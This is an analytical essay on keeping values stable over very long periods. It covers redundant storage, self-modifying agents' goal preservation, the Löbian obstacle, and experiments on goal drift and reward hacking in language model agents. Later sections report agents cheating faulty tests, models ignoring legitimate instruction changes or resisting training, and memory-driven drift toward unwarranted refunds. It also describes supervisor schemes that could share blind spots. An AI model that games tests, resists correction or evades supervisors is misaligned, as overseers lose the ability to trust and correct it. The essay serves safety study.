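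The redundancy needed for reliability grows slowly with the length of the computation. Finnveden and colleagues explain that the error rate falls exponentially as hardware increases, so a computation of *w* steps needs redundancy proportional only to log *w*, and total operations proportional to *w* log *w*. Going from a million steps to a trillion therefore multiplies the number of operations by two million, compared with one million for a machine that never errs. Some schemes do better, but Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991) proved that networks of unreliable parts need the logarithmic factor to compute whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. *Reliable Computation in Computing Systems Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968) shows that a computer made entirely of unreliable parts can also operate reliably on the information in its memory.

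### Failures that copies share

The calculation for the 21 files assumed that they fail independently. Suppose there is also a one in a million chance per year that a single event, such as a fault in software that every site runs, ruins all the files at once.

| Files | Yearly risk from independent damage | Chance of lasting a million years without the shared cause | Chance with the shared cause |
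|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.002% |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 71% | 26% |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 98.8% | 36% |
| 21 | 3 in 10^17 | over 99.99999% | 37% |

With 21 files, the shared cause is about 30 billion times as likely as independent damage, so a thousand files would be no safer than 21. The community can raise the 37% only by making the shared cause rarer or by keeping some files where it can't reach them.

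Baker and colleagues find the same pattern in their model. For their example disk, each extra copy multiplies the expected time to data loss by about four million if failures are independent, but only by ten in the worst case they consider. In one of their examples, the attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed a data centre in New York, and its work passed to a backup across the river, as planned. But staff couldn't get there through the chaos in the streets, and the backup eventually failed too.

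Rosenthal (2010), in *Bit Preservation*, disputes the common claim that engineers have solved the problem of keeping bits intact. For a petabyte (a million gigabytes) to have an even chance of surviving a century without error, each bit would need a half-life of 8 × 10^17 years, about 60 million times the age of the universe. A test at the physics laboratory CERN implied that bits in the professional storage systems of the time had a half-life of at most 200 million years. Rosenthal doubts that copying and checking could close this gap at an affordable price. He adds that no feasible experiment could confirm that they had closed it, and that identical systems can share the same software bug.

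Much of Rosenthal's pessimism concerns money, since archives have small budgets and ever more data. These limits would matter less to a community that wanted to preserve one mind. By his figures, keeping a petabyte online cost about $1.5 million a year in 2007, so 21 copies would have cost a little over $30 million a year, which a world government could easily afford. Money helps less with the problems he raises with shared bugs and testing. The community could pay for several different designs, but it couldn't be sure that they had no weakness in common.

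Natural disasters are another shared cause. Toby Ord estimates that they have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse, which is the same one in a million per year. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a civilisation of AIs would face far less danger. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly because their dust blocks sunlight for years and kills plants, and AIs could run on nuclear power or stored energy instead. Diseases wouldn't infect them, and computer viruses would be very unlikely to evolve by accident, because natural viruses evolve through copying errors, which digital error correction removes. Complex life on Earth will probably die out in one to two billion years as the Sun changes, so a longer plan requires moving to other star systems. These arguments cover only known dangers and leave out deliberate attack.

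### What to store

The sentence "no one may be owned" has 19 characters, or 152 bits. At the error rate in the CERN test, a single copy might last about two million years before a bit flipped, if someone kept replacing the hardware without introducing errors. At the same rate, a mind that filled a petabyte would have at least 28 million bits flip every year, so it would depend completely on error correction.

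The sentence is easier to preserve but much less useful because, like the Bible, it contains none of its authors' judgement about cases they never imagined. Future readers also need working equipment and knowledge of the format. *A tape I cannot read* describes how Al Kossow of the Computer History Museum recovered a 1973 version of the Unix operating system in December 2025. The tape had sat forgotten at the University of Utah for about half a century, and he needed specialised equipment to read its magnetic signal.

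The community could instead store an AI that interprets the rule. Finnveden and colleagues imagine it discussing difficult cases with the founders at length and keeping a huge record of their views, which it could use to predict their answers to new questions. For instance, the founders could tell it whether a person may own a copy of her own mind. But if the AI misunderstood something in training, error correction would preserve that misunderstanding too.

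A whole-brain emulation of a founder would supply the founder's own judgement at any level of detail. But human goals are partly selfish, so two copies of the same founder might each pursue their own happiness and come into conflict. Emulations would also keep the human tendency to change in ways that serve no purpose. Finnveden and colleagues therefore expect newly designed AI to give more control over goals, and they think it will arrive sooner than emulation. MacAskill's Forethought essay compares restarting the original AI to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the American constitution.

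### When the hazard falls over time

If the risk of loss stays at 1% per century, the chance of surviving a million years is about 2 in 10^44. If the risk starts at 1% but halves every century, the risks are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, which never add up to more than 2%. The chance of survival then levels off at about 98%, however long the future lasts, and half of the total risk comes in the first century.

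The values have a chance of lasting forever only if the hazards of all future centuries add up to a finite total. The hazard can fall every century and still fall too slowly for this. Suppose it is 1% in the first century, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. The sum of these hazards grows without limit, so the values will eventually be lost. But it grows so slowly that they have a 91% chance of lasting a million years, 85% for a billion and 79% for a trillion.

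MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government uses each period in power to secure one twice as long, resembles this slower decline. If the risk of failure is 1% in every period, the yearly hazard halves only when the period doubles. The government's 84% chance of lasting a million years therefore falls to 76% for a billion and 69% for a trillion. The government comes close to permanent safety on any timescale that matters to people today, though it never reaches it.

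Neither pattern holds if some dangers don't decline. If the hazard halves every century, the chance of surviving a million years is 98%, but if the hazard can't fall below one in a million per year, that chance drops to 36%. A regime can learn to prevent coups by studying failed ones, but it can't learn this way from a disaster that would destroy it the first time.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that starting small makes long-term stability easier because an institution can spread the cost over time, develop the technology as it goes, and postpone deciding exactly which values to fix. MacAskill's *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025) describes a benign version of this process. (A "viatopia" is a society on course for a nearly ideal future.) A leading country might pause advanced AI development for a month to think, then decide whether to extend the pause. A world convention might write a constitution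 that lasts one year, then renegotiate it.

A reader of MacAskill's post objects that his government example assumes that the rulers' motives stay constant, while people who pause to reflect may change theirs. The objection also matters for the example itself, because rulers who secure another 40 years in power preserve their values only if they still hold them at the end. The reader adds that a series of constitutions, each binding for longer than the last, could itself become a gradual lock-in.

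### Whether a civilisation is bound to settle

The same calculation applies to the argument by Finnveden and colleagues that a civilisation with a fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state will eventually do so. The argument fails if that chance falls too quickly. If it starts at 1% per century and halves every century, the civilisation has only about a 2% chance of ever entering a stable state.

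Finnveden and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a civilisation is already stable in some respect if stable states that once seemed fairly likely have become permanently very unlikely. For example, a world that had made dictatorship permanently impossible would be stable in that respect, even if it never settled anything else.

The argument also works if the state is only nearly stable. A civilisation with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of entering such a state, and a 1 in 10 million chance per year of leaving it, would spend 99.99% of its time in one. But it might preserve different values each time, and the community's rule could be missing from all of them.

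Even if the world is sure to reach a stable state, that state may not preserve today's values. Other values could become permanent instead, or extinction could leave none. Suppose that each year, people with present-day values have a one in 200 chance of losing their influence and a one in 1,000 chance of securing those values permanently. The probability that they succeed in time is (1/1,000) / (1/1,000 + 1/200), or one in six. Tomasik, who expects a great deal of drift before anything settles, would presumably put it lower. If AGI raised the yearly chance of success to one in 50, the probability would be 80%, which is closer to MacAskill's view. But rivals could use the same technology. If two other groups were equally able to secure their own values first, the probability would fall to 31%.

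### Changes that error correction doesn't catch

Error correction can ensure that a machine stores its data and runs its program correctly. As Finnveden and colleagues point out, it does not protect against changes that result from correct processing. A mind that applies "no one may be owned" to a changing world has to keep learning. If its values consist of many habits and intuitions, as human values seem to, learning may change what it wants.

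Suppose 21 copies of a founder's mind study a persuasive argument that owning a mind doesn't wrong it if it was designed to enjoy being property. All 21 may come to accept this kind of ownership, even though every circuit works and every bit is correct. A vote among them would reveal no error, because they all changed in the same direction for the same reason. An extra copy that has never run still has the founder's original views, but it can't judge the argument until someone wakes it and explains what has happened in the meantime.

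## Whether agents keep their goals when they change themselves

A copy of a founder's mind that can rewrite its own program or design its successors has some choice about what it will value later. Many writers expect an agent with this power to keep its current goals.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, calls goal preservation a "drive", meaning a tendency that advanced AI will have unless its designers counteract it. In his example, an arsonist wants to change a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. The agent resists because it judges its future self by what it wants now, and that future self would burn books.

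Yudkowsky makes the same point about a human. Someone offers a pacifist a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses, even though he would be content afterwards, because he knows that he would then kill, and he doesn't want anyone to die.

An agent that wants books to survive doesn't have to care about its own values as such. It protects its love of books only as a means to that end. If changing its goals would serve its present goals better, the same reasoning favours the change. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of criminal systems that agree to value obeying the law to avoid prison. An agent might also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, and let everyone know, so that nobody has a reason to blackmail it.

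The argument also assumes that the agent has definite goals to protect. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to clarify their goals and turn them into utility functions, which give every outcome a score. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a talk on the same subject, describes a chess player whose makers also want it to play checkers. It has to decide how much each game counts, and its old goals may not determine the answer. A mind with mixed and partly conflicting values, as humans have, could therefore change its values while making them precise enough to protect.

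### Three ways to judge a change

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) puts Omohundro's argument into mathematical form. In its model, an agent at step *t* acts on the world and also picks the utility function it will have at the next step. Its current utility function, *u*ₜ, gives any history of events a score from 0 to 1. Its policy, π, is the rule that picks its actions. Later scores count for less, discounted by a factor γ per step.

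Suppose the agent is working out the value *Q* of an action. If *h*ₖ is the history up to step *k*, E is an average over possible futures, and the sums run from *k* = *t* onwards, it could use any of these formulas:

- **Hedonistic:** *Q* = E[Σ γ^(*k*−*t*) · *u*ₖ₊₁(*h*ₖ)], with π choosing all later actions
- **Ignorant:** *Q* = E[Σ γ^(*k*−*t*) · *u*ₜ(*h*ₖ)], with π choosing all later actions
- **Realistic:** *Q* = E[Σ γ^(*k*−*t*) · *u*ₜ(*h*ₖ)], with πₜ₊₁, πₜ₊₂ and so on choosing the later actions

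A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that time. An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function, but predicts that it will keep acting as it does now even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts how it would act after the modification.

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that earns rewards for playing chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99, so the highest possible total is 100. The agent earns an average of 0.6 per step if it keeps playing, but only 0.1 if it rewrites its function, because it then stops trying to win.

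| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of rewriting its function | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 100 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 60 | 10 | Plays on |

After changing itself, the hedonistic agent might care only about staying switched on to keep its perfect score. The ignorant agent has no reason to change itself or to avoid doing so, so it could damage itself by accident.

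Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts with the best policy by its original utility function will only ever adopt policies that perform equally well by that function. It may still rewrite its code to run faster. Its designers therefore don't have to penalise self-modification, and such a penalty could also block harmless improvements.

Everitt and colleagues call part of this result "nearly tautological", because the realistic agent maximises the original utility function, which is also their measure of success. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows what goal preservation depends on. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), several common kinds of learning system break its assumptions. "Model-free" systems learn which actions lead to reward without predicting the consequences. Others, such as those that use Q-learning, estimate the future as if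 they would always choose the best action, regardless of what they will actually do. And a learned utility function may assign higher utility to outcomes in which it is changed.

The theorem also assumes that the world responds only to what the agent does, not to how its mind works. This excludes the reformed criminal and the agent that can't be blackmailed, because others treat them differently once they know what they value. The theorem doesn't rule out the chess player tampering with the chess program so that it reports false wins, since that would leave the utility function intact and corrupt only the information the function is applied to.

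A realistic agent will also resist its designers' attempts to correct its function if they gave it the wrong one. If they meant it to learn its values gradually, it may want to stop itself from learning, because further learning would change the function it uses to judge the future. A community that hoped to preserve a procedure for moral reflection could preserve the procedure's first conclusions instead. To avoid this, the agent's designers would have to make following the procedure part of its original goal.

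Real agents also make mistakes. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) extends the model to agents that sometimes choose slightly worse actions than the best, and finds that the damage can grow exponentially. Discounting helps explain why. Suppose the chess player overlooks losses smaller than 0.01 out of a possible 100. It might then accept a change that ruins everything it values from 917 steps ahead onwards, because at γ = 0.99 all those later steps together are worth less than 0.01 to it today. To guard a value for a million years, an agent therefore has to care about the distant future nearly as much as the present, or choose almost perfectly.

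### Slides made of small steps

A pacifist refuses a pill that would turn him into a killer. The writer Scott Alexander popularised a harder version of this case, in which someone offers the pacifist a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He could do a great deal of good with the money, so he takes the pill. He then gets the same offer again, but now he is slightly less reluctant to kill.

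As a simple model, suppose there are 100 pills. At the start, the pacifist values taking *k* of them at *k* − *k*²/60, where *k* is the money in millions and *k*²/60 is the harm he might do. After taking *n* pills, he cares only (100 − *n*)% as much about the harm, so he values a final total of *k* pills at *k* − (1 − *n*/100) · *k*²/60.

At first he thinks 30 pills would be ideal, with a value of 15. But once he has taken 30, he would like a 31st. If he looks only one pill ahead, he accepts every offer and ends up with no reluctance to kill. By his original values, this outcome is worth −67, far worse than taking none.

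If he can predict his later choices, he stops at 43. He would like a 44th pill for its own sake, but he knows that taking it would lead him to continue to 63. By his original values, stopping at 43 is worth about 12. With foresight, he therefore avoids the disaster but still goes somewhat past the point he would have chosen.

The pacifist can do better by committing to a limit before he starts. He could hand the money to a friend with orders to give it all away if he ever takes a 31st pill. Alexander calls such a limit a "Schelling fence", after the economist Thomas Schelling. It works only if the pacifist, once the pills have changed him, still cares about losing the money and can't persuade the friend to raise the limit.

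The community could slide in the same way. Its courts might allow a year's forced labour for murderers, then for thieves, then for debtors, with each exception seeming small to judges used to the previous one. A clause that forbids all exceptions would stop this. But it might also stop the courts from extending the rule to digital minds, if the founders wrote it so tightly that nobody may reinterpret "no one". Such a clause blocks both drift and endorsed change unless the founders can tell them apart in advance.

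Engineers who work with AI agents face a practical version of the problem. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that goal drift is harder to catch than plain errors because it builds up gradually through actions that each look plausible. A check at the end may find the drift only after the agent has done a lot of misdirected work.

### A billion changes

An agent that judges every change to itself by its present values can still misjudge one. Yudkowsky wants the agent to prove that each change is safe, because even small risks add up over many changes. If each change has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the chance that they survive a billion changes is (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹), or about 37%. This is the formula for survival over many years, with changes in place of years. For a 99% chance of survival, the risk per change would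 have to be about one in 100 billion. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could reach such confidence by ordinary judgement.

The figure of 37% depends on the failures being independent. Independence makes a long chain of changes riskier, because each change is a separate chance to fail, whereas it makes a file safer when a community stores several copies, because the copies rarely fail together. If the only danger were a flaw in the agent's method of checking that either ruined the first change or never did any harm, the whole chain would be only as risky as one change.

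An agent could also change itself less often. If each change carried a one in 1,000 risk of losing its goals, it could make ten changes and have a 99% chance of keeping them. Over a million years, though, that would be only one change every 100,000 years, and rivals that improved themselves faster might overtake it.

A reader of *Working through a small tiling result*, a post about agents that prove their successors safe, suggests instead that each generation could accept a small risk, with the risks shrinking fast enough that the whole chain's chance of surviving stays close to one. The post's author replies that the agent would first need a reason to trust the probabilities it uses. An agent that relies on proofs seems to avoid this difficulty but has a different problem.

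### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in a 2013 draft. The difficulty is that a system of proof cannot in general prove that its own proofs are trustworthy. *Working through a small tiling result* illustrates this difficulty with a program that is either offered chocolate or shown the code of another program and asked whether it accepts that program as its successor. The designer wants every program in the chain to accept the chocolate.

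A program is "good" if it accepts the chocolate and every program in any chain of successors starting from it does too. The obvious design is a program, X, that accepts the chocolate and accepts a successor only if it can prove, in some mathematical theory *T*, that the successor is good. This design runs into a problem when someone offers X an exact copy of itself.

1. To accept the copy, X has to prove in *T* that X is good.
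2. X accepts any successor that *T* proves to be good. So X has to show in *T* that, for every program Y, if *T* proves Y is good, then Y really is good.
3. This has to hold even if Y is a program that refuses chocolate.
4. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, says that if *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*", then *T* also proves *P*. Taking *P* to be "Y is good", *T* proves that the program that refuses chocolate is good.
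5. *T* can also prove that this program is not good, simply by running it. So *T* contradicts itself, and its proofs are worthless.

So if *T* is consistent, X can't accept even a perfect copy of itself. It can accept a successor that relies on a weaker theory, because a stronger theory can prove a weaker one trustworthy. But each successor then has to use a weaker theory than the last, so it can prove less. A designer who starts with 100 levels of strength gets at most 100 successions.

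The obstacle also arises outside programs that search for proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard assumptions about knowledge and belief, used in many models in economics and philosophy, lead to the same contradiction when an agent reasons about itself. It offers two alternative logics that avoid the contradiction.

*Working through a small tiling result* describes a partial way round the obstacle for proof-seeking programs. It redefines a good program as one that accepts the chocolate and accepts only successors that are *provably* good in the same sense. X can then accept its own copy, because it can prove that the copy will accept a successor only with a proof, which is all the definition now requires of the copy's choice of successors. X no longer has to show that those future proofs will be correct.

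According to the post, the solution is brittle, and others proposed the idea at least 13 years earlier. X would still reject a harmless successor that looked for a proof that a proof exists, instead of the proof itself. Anyone who trusts *T* can conclude from outside that the whole chain will accept the chocolate, but X can't conclude this using *T* alone.

### Trusting a successor nobody can predict

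An agent usually builds a successor to find better solutions than it could find itself. It therefore can't check in advance everything the successor will do, and needs more general reasons to trust it. Researchers call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who pointed out that an author can't know exactly what a character smarter than himself would do. An agent that could list all its successor's future actions might avoid the Löbian obstacle by checking them one by one, but it would gain little from having a successor.

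In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport look for conditions under which agents keep their properties. They say a property "tiles", like a pattern repeating across a floor, if agents that have it aren't motivated to change it. They build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities.

An agent may also have reasons to change itself because of how it makes decisions. Demski and colleagues describe a being that predicts people perfectly and tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the being asks for $10. If it lands tails, the being pays $100, but only to someone who would have handed over the $10. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. An agent that decides after seeing the coin refuses to pay on heads, because by then paying can only lose it money. Before the toss, it would therefore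 want to rewrite itself so that it pays.

"Updateless" decision theory removes that motive. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation, so it pays without having to be rewritten. Demski and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it doesn't know exactly what it will do later.

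The assumptions are strong. Each modification may change the agent's response to only one situation and may not trigger further modifications. The agent must also know how good its best future choice will be before it knows which choice that is, like a chess player who knows how strong their next move will be before finding it. Demski and colleagues suspect that some limits would remain even in a more realistic theorem, because an agent will never have seen all the consequences of a permanent change and so can't learn from experience whether it was a good idea.

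To make such results more realistic, they propose starting from logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that it hasn't yet proved or disproved. It sets these probabilities like market prices, so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits by betting against it. It also comes to defer to its later probabilities: if it learns that it will later give a statement a 70% probability, it moves towards 70% now. But this holds only in the limit, and its early probabilities can be almost anything.

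A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, relaxes the requirement that the agent know the value of its future choices exactly. If its estimate is off by at most ε, it prefers modifying itself to staying the same by at most ε. Under further conditions, the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

Even this would not guarantee that a value lasts, because the average error can shrink to zero while the total risk grows without limit. An agent that made one serious mistake at step 10, another at step 100, another at step 1,000 and so on would have an average error that approached zero, but it would never stop making mistakes, and any one of them could make it lose the value.

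In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), Demski records an attempt to strengthen the theorems by letting instances of an agent communicate. In *Seeking Collaborators*, he calls self-trust the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification. None of these results yet covers an agent that resembles a working AI system.

### What machine-checked proofs change

In 2026, AI systems wrote machine-checked proofs of major theorems in days or weeks. This removes one practical objection to Yudkowsky's proposal, namely that nobody could do the work of proving a billion changes safe. An AI could now write many of the proofs, and a small, simple program could check them.

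Better provers don't remove the Löbian obstacle, because it is a theorem. Someone still has to write a formal statement that means "this successor has the same goal" before a prover can show that a program satisfies it.

Stating that a successor has the same goals as the original is fairly easy for a program that maximises an explicit utility function, because the statement can refer to the function. A language model has no such function. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training, and its goals, as far as it has any, are spread among them. Designers could require a successor to give the same answer as the original to every possible question, but then it could never learn anything. If they allow some answers to differ, they have to specify which differences reflect new knowledge and which reflect new values. For the rule "no one may be owned", this would require formal definitions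 of "someone" and "own" that cover cases the founders never imagined.

A mistake in that statement would affect every proof that relied on it. The agent could prove a billion changes safe without a logical error and still lose its goal, because each proof would establish the wrong property.

Working systems that modify themselves don't use proofs of this kind. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a theoretical "Gödel machine" that rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe its practical descendants, coding agents that edit their own programs and keep the versions that score well on programming tests. They find that a high score doesn't reliably predict whether a version will lead to further improvements. If tests can't reliably predict improvement, which programmers can at least measure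 afterwards, they probably can't reliably predict which versions will keep their goals.

### How well language models hold on to a goal

Researchers can at least measure whether existing AI systems keep pursuing an assigned goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The model started with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news reports and emails that pushed it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch.

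Each run's drift score came from comparing it with a run that had no such pressure. If the model put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% with it, the score was 0.2. After 30 rounds, models whose goal was profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those whose goal was low emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. When the instructions stressed that the assigned goal was the model's "one and only goal", the scores fell sharply.

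In a harder test, the model first had to pursue profit as a temporary means and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying the right shares in all 240 runs, some of which exceeded 90,000 tokens (about 67,500 words). Most models were better at buying the right shares than at selling the wrong ones they already held.

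Arike and colleagues tested three explanations for the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, the models drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that models continue the patterns in their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. They also tested whether some models drift less because they keep reasoning about their original goal. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a record that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had begun, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet started to drift when it continued one from GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences weren't statistically significant either, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still drifted much less than GPT-4o mini in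 both cases.

Some of this may not be value drift. The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which training had already taught the models to value. A model that gives up its assigned goal because an email says pensioners need the money may be holding on to an older goal. Other experiments have found that language models sometimes act to prevent training from changing their values.

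Newer models drift less. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment test with models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the models except GPT-4o mini, which was included for comparison, showed essentially no drift over 30 rounds.

Several newer models, among them Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, kept to the goal when they ran the fund from the start, but not when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from it. They continued to pursue the wrong goal even though they could read the original instructions and the record of GPT-4o mini's decisions. In the hardest version of the test, which included a 32-round temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently brought the fund back in line with the original goal within ten rounds. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested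 new money correctly, but failed to sell the shares they had inherited.

Persistence can also be a fault. In a further test, Menon and colleagues changed the official instructions after 15 rounds, from maximising profit to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The original goal lasted, but because the models failed to follow a legitimate correction.

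### How cheating spreads between agents

Menon and colleagues studied a model that inherits a record from one predecessor. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that see one another's work, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and only code written to trick it would pass. The instructions forbade tricking the test, but an honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

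When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% among those that saw only honest work. A single example was often enough to lead agents to cheat. For the model GPT-4.1, one accepted cheat in the team's record raised the rate from 9% to 86%.

Approval explains part of the effect. When Vaid added a line saying an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But other agents can still learn how to pass the test from a rejected cheat. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that saw the cheats still cheated.

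In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one test with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain the variation, so language models aren't inevitably susceptible to bad examples.

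The agents' underlying programs hadn't changed either, since Vaid used finished models whose internal numbers stayed fixed. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. But the figure was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The bad example influenced the agents mainly while they could still see it, much as a person might break a rule in bad company without coming to believe the rule is wrong.

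### Agents that change through memory, tools and training

A fresh start offers less protection if agents keep their earlier experience. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) finds that agents that improve themselves can become less safe, whether they train on their own output, store memories, build tools or rearrange their own procedures. Safety declined after self-training even when the training material contained nothing openly harmful. Adding a step that merely combined several answers into one could also make unsafe behaviour more common.

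*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how this can happen through memory. The agent saves interactions that earned good feedback and later uses similar ones to guide its decisions. Suppose a customer service agent gets its best ratings when it grants refunds. It may save those cases, consult them whenever someone complains, and end up granting refunds to people who aren't owed them, even though nobody changed its instructions. *Your Agent May Misevolve* suggests that such agents rely too much on past successes without examining them critically.

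This is closer to lasting value change than anything in the investment tests, because the agent carries the change into its next task. It also resembles the pacifist's slide, since each saved case makes the next one easier to accept. These agents fail Everitt and colleagues' conditions for preserving goals. They adopt a memory or tool because it worked, without first predicting how it will affect their later choices and judging those effects by their original goal.

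### From experiments to millions of years

The experiments test only a tiny part of what long-term stability requires. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right shares in all 240 runs, but an agent that fails an average of one run in 80 would still have a 5% chance of doing the same. If that agent faced one comparable test a year, it would have only a 50% chance of lasting 55 years without a failure.

Unlike engineers who test storage by waiting, AI researchers can run many copies of an agent at once, so 28 million tests without a failure would be expensive but wouldn't take 28 million years. Such a trial would establish the failure rate only for the situations it included. An agent that guards a rule for a million years will meet situations that nobody today can write a test for, and by then it may have replaced every part of itself that the trial examined.

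The failures are also weak evidence for pessimism. Most of the agents that drifted had received their goal in a few sentences of instructions, and nobody had designed them to keep it for long. In the investment test, every model drifted in 2025, but a year later newer models showed almost no drift, except when they inherited a bad record. To support pessimism, someone would need to show that some drift remains however well people design the agent. But nobody has yet built the kind of learning agent that would support optimism, one that reliably predicts how each change will affect its values and judges the change by its current values.

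## How an institution could detect and correct drift

Nobody has yet built a learning agent that is sure to keep its goals, but an institution might keep its values even if some of its members lose theirs. In their Forethought paper, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how an institution of AI systems could do this. It would leave the most important decisions to systems that have experienced very little since their makers last tested them, and use those systems to check the others.

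Designers who understood how training shapes an AI's goals could build an AI without some of the things that change human values, such as hunger, ageing and social pressure. The AI would still learn, so its design has to guard against the changes that learning makes to its values.

### Restarting the original judge

Suppose the founders train an AI judge to interpret "no one may be owned", test it thoroughly and store it with error correction. When an unfamiliar question comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy of the judge, briefs it on the case and asks for a verdict. The copy has no experience of the intervening centuries, so only the briefing could change its values.

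The briefing could still badly distort the judge's verdict. If the world has changed greatly, the judge has to learn many facts before it can understand the question, and different summaries of the same case may lead to different verdicts. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting several copies of the judge and giving each the evidence and arguments in a different order. Some copies can advise on how to brief the others, and afterwards they can all discuss the case.

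Suppose that 30% of reasonable briefings would lead the judge to answer yes and the rest would lead it to answer no. Three copies of the judge, each given a randomly chosen briefing, would disagree 63% of the time, and nine copies would disagree 96% of the time. With enough copies, the institution would probably notice that the answer depends on the briefing.

Starting nine copies to judge every decision would be slow, so ordinary systems could aim to do whatever the judges would recommend. A supervisor can check separately whether a system predicts the judges' verdicts accurately and whether it aims to follow them. The supervisor can easily check the predictions by asking the judges. A system that aims to follow the judges also has a reason to consult them when it is unsure, whereas a system with its own version of the values might act on a mistaken reading of them. If every system had its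 own version, small differences could grow into conflicts.

A flaw in the judges would affect the whole institution. Finnveden and colleagues suggest keeping several sources of interpretation, which would settle their disagreements before anyone acted. A question might take years to travel between distant stars, so local systems there would have to rely more on their own understanding.

### Resets, supervisors and votes

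For work that doesn't need long experience, the institution can often reset its AI workers to a state it has already tested. Suppose each worker has a 0.1% chance per month of drifting. Without resets, 11% would have drifted after ten years and 45% after fifty. With monthly resets, the share would stay at or below about 0.1%. Resets also make testing easier, because testers only have to consider what a worker might encounter in a month.

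An AI worker that loses its memory every month can't run a ten-year project, so for jobs like this Finnveden and colleagues propose supervision by systems with less experience. The supervisor may not understand the project well enough to judge every decision, but it can stop actions that might be catastrophic. For research, the institution could experiment to find the smallest change that gives a trusted AI a particular skill, then test the altered version before it starts work.

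Suppose the institution has a million workers, and each month 1,000 of them drift and each attempt one catastrophic act. If a supervisor misses one attempt in 1,000, one succeeds every month on average. A second independent supervisor cuts this to once in 83 years, a third to once in 83,000 years, and a fourth to once in 83 million years. With four supervisors, the institution has a 98.8% chance of avoiding catastrophe for a million years. But supervisors copied from the same original might all overlook the same trick, in which case the fourth would add very little.

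Voting removes drift that is effectively random. Several systems with slightly different backgrounds judge the same question, and the institution follows the majority. If nine systems each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about once in 1,100 decisions. Extra votes, like extra copies of a stored file, don't help when the errors share a cause, such as an argument that misleads every voter.

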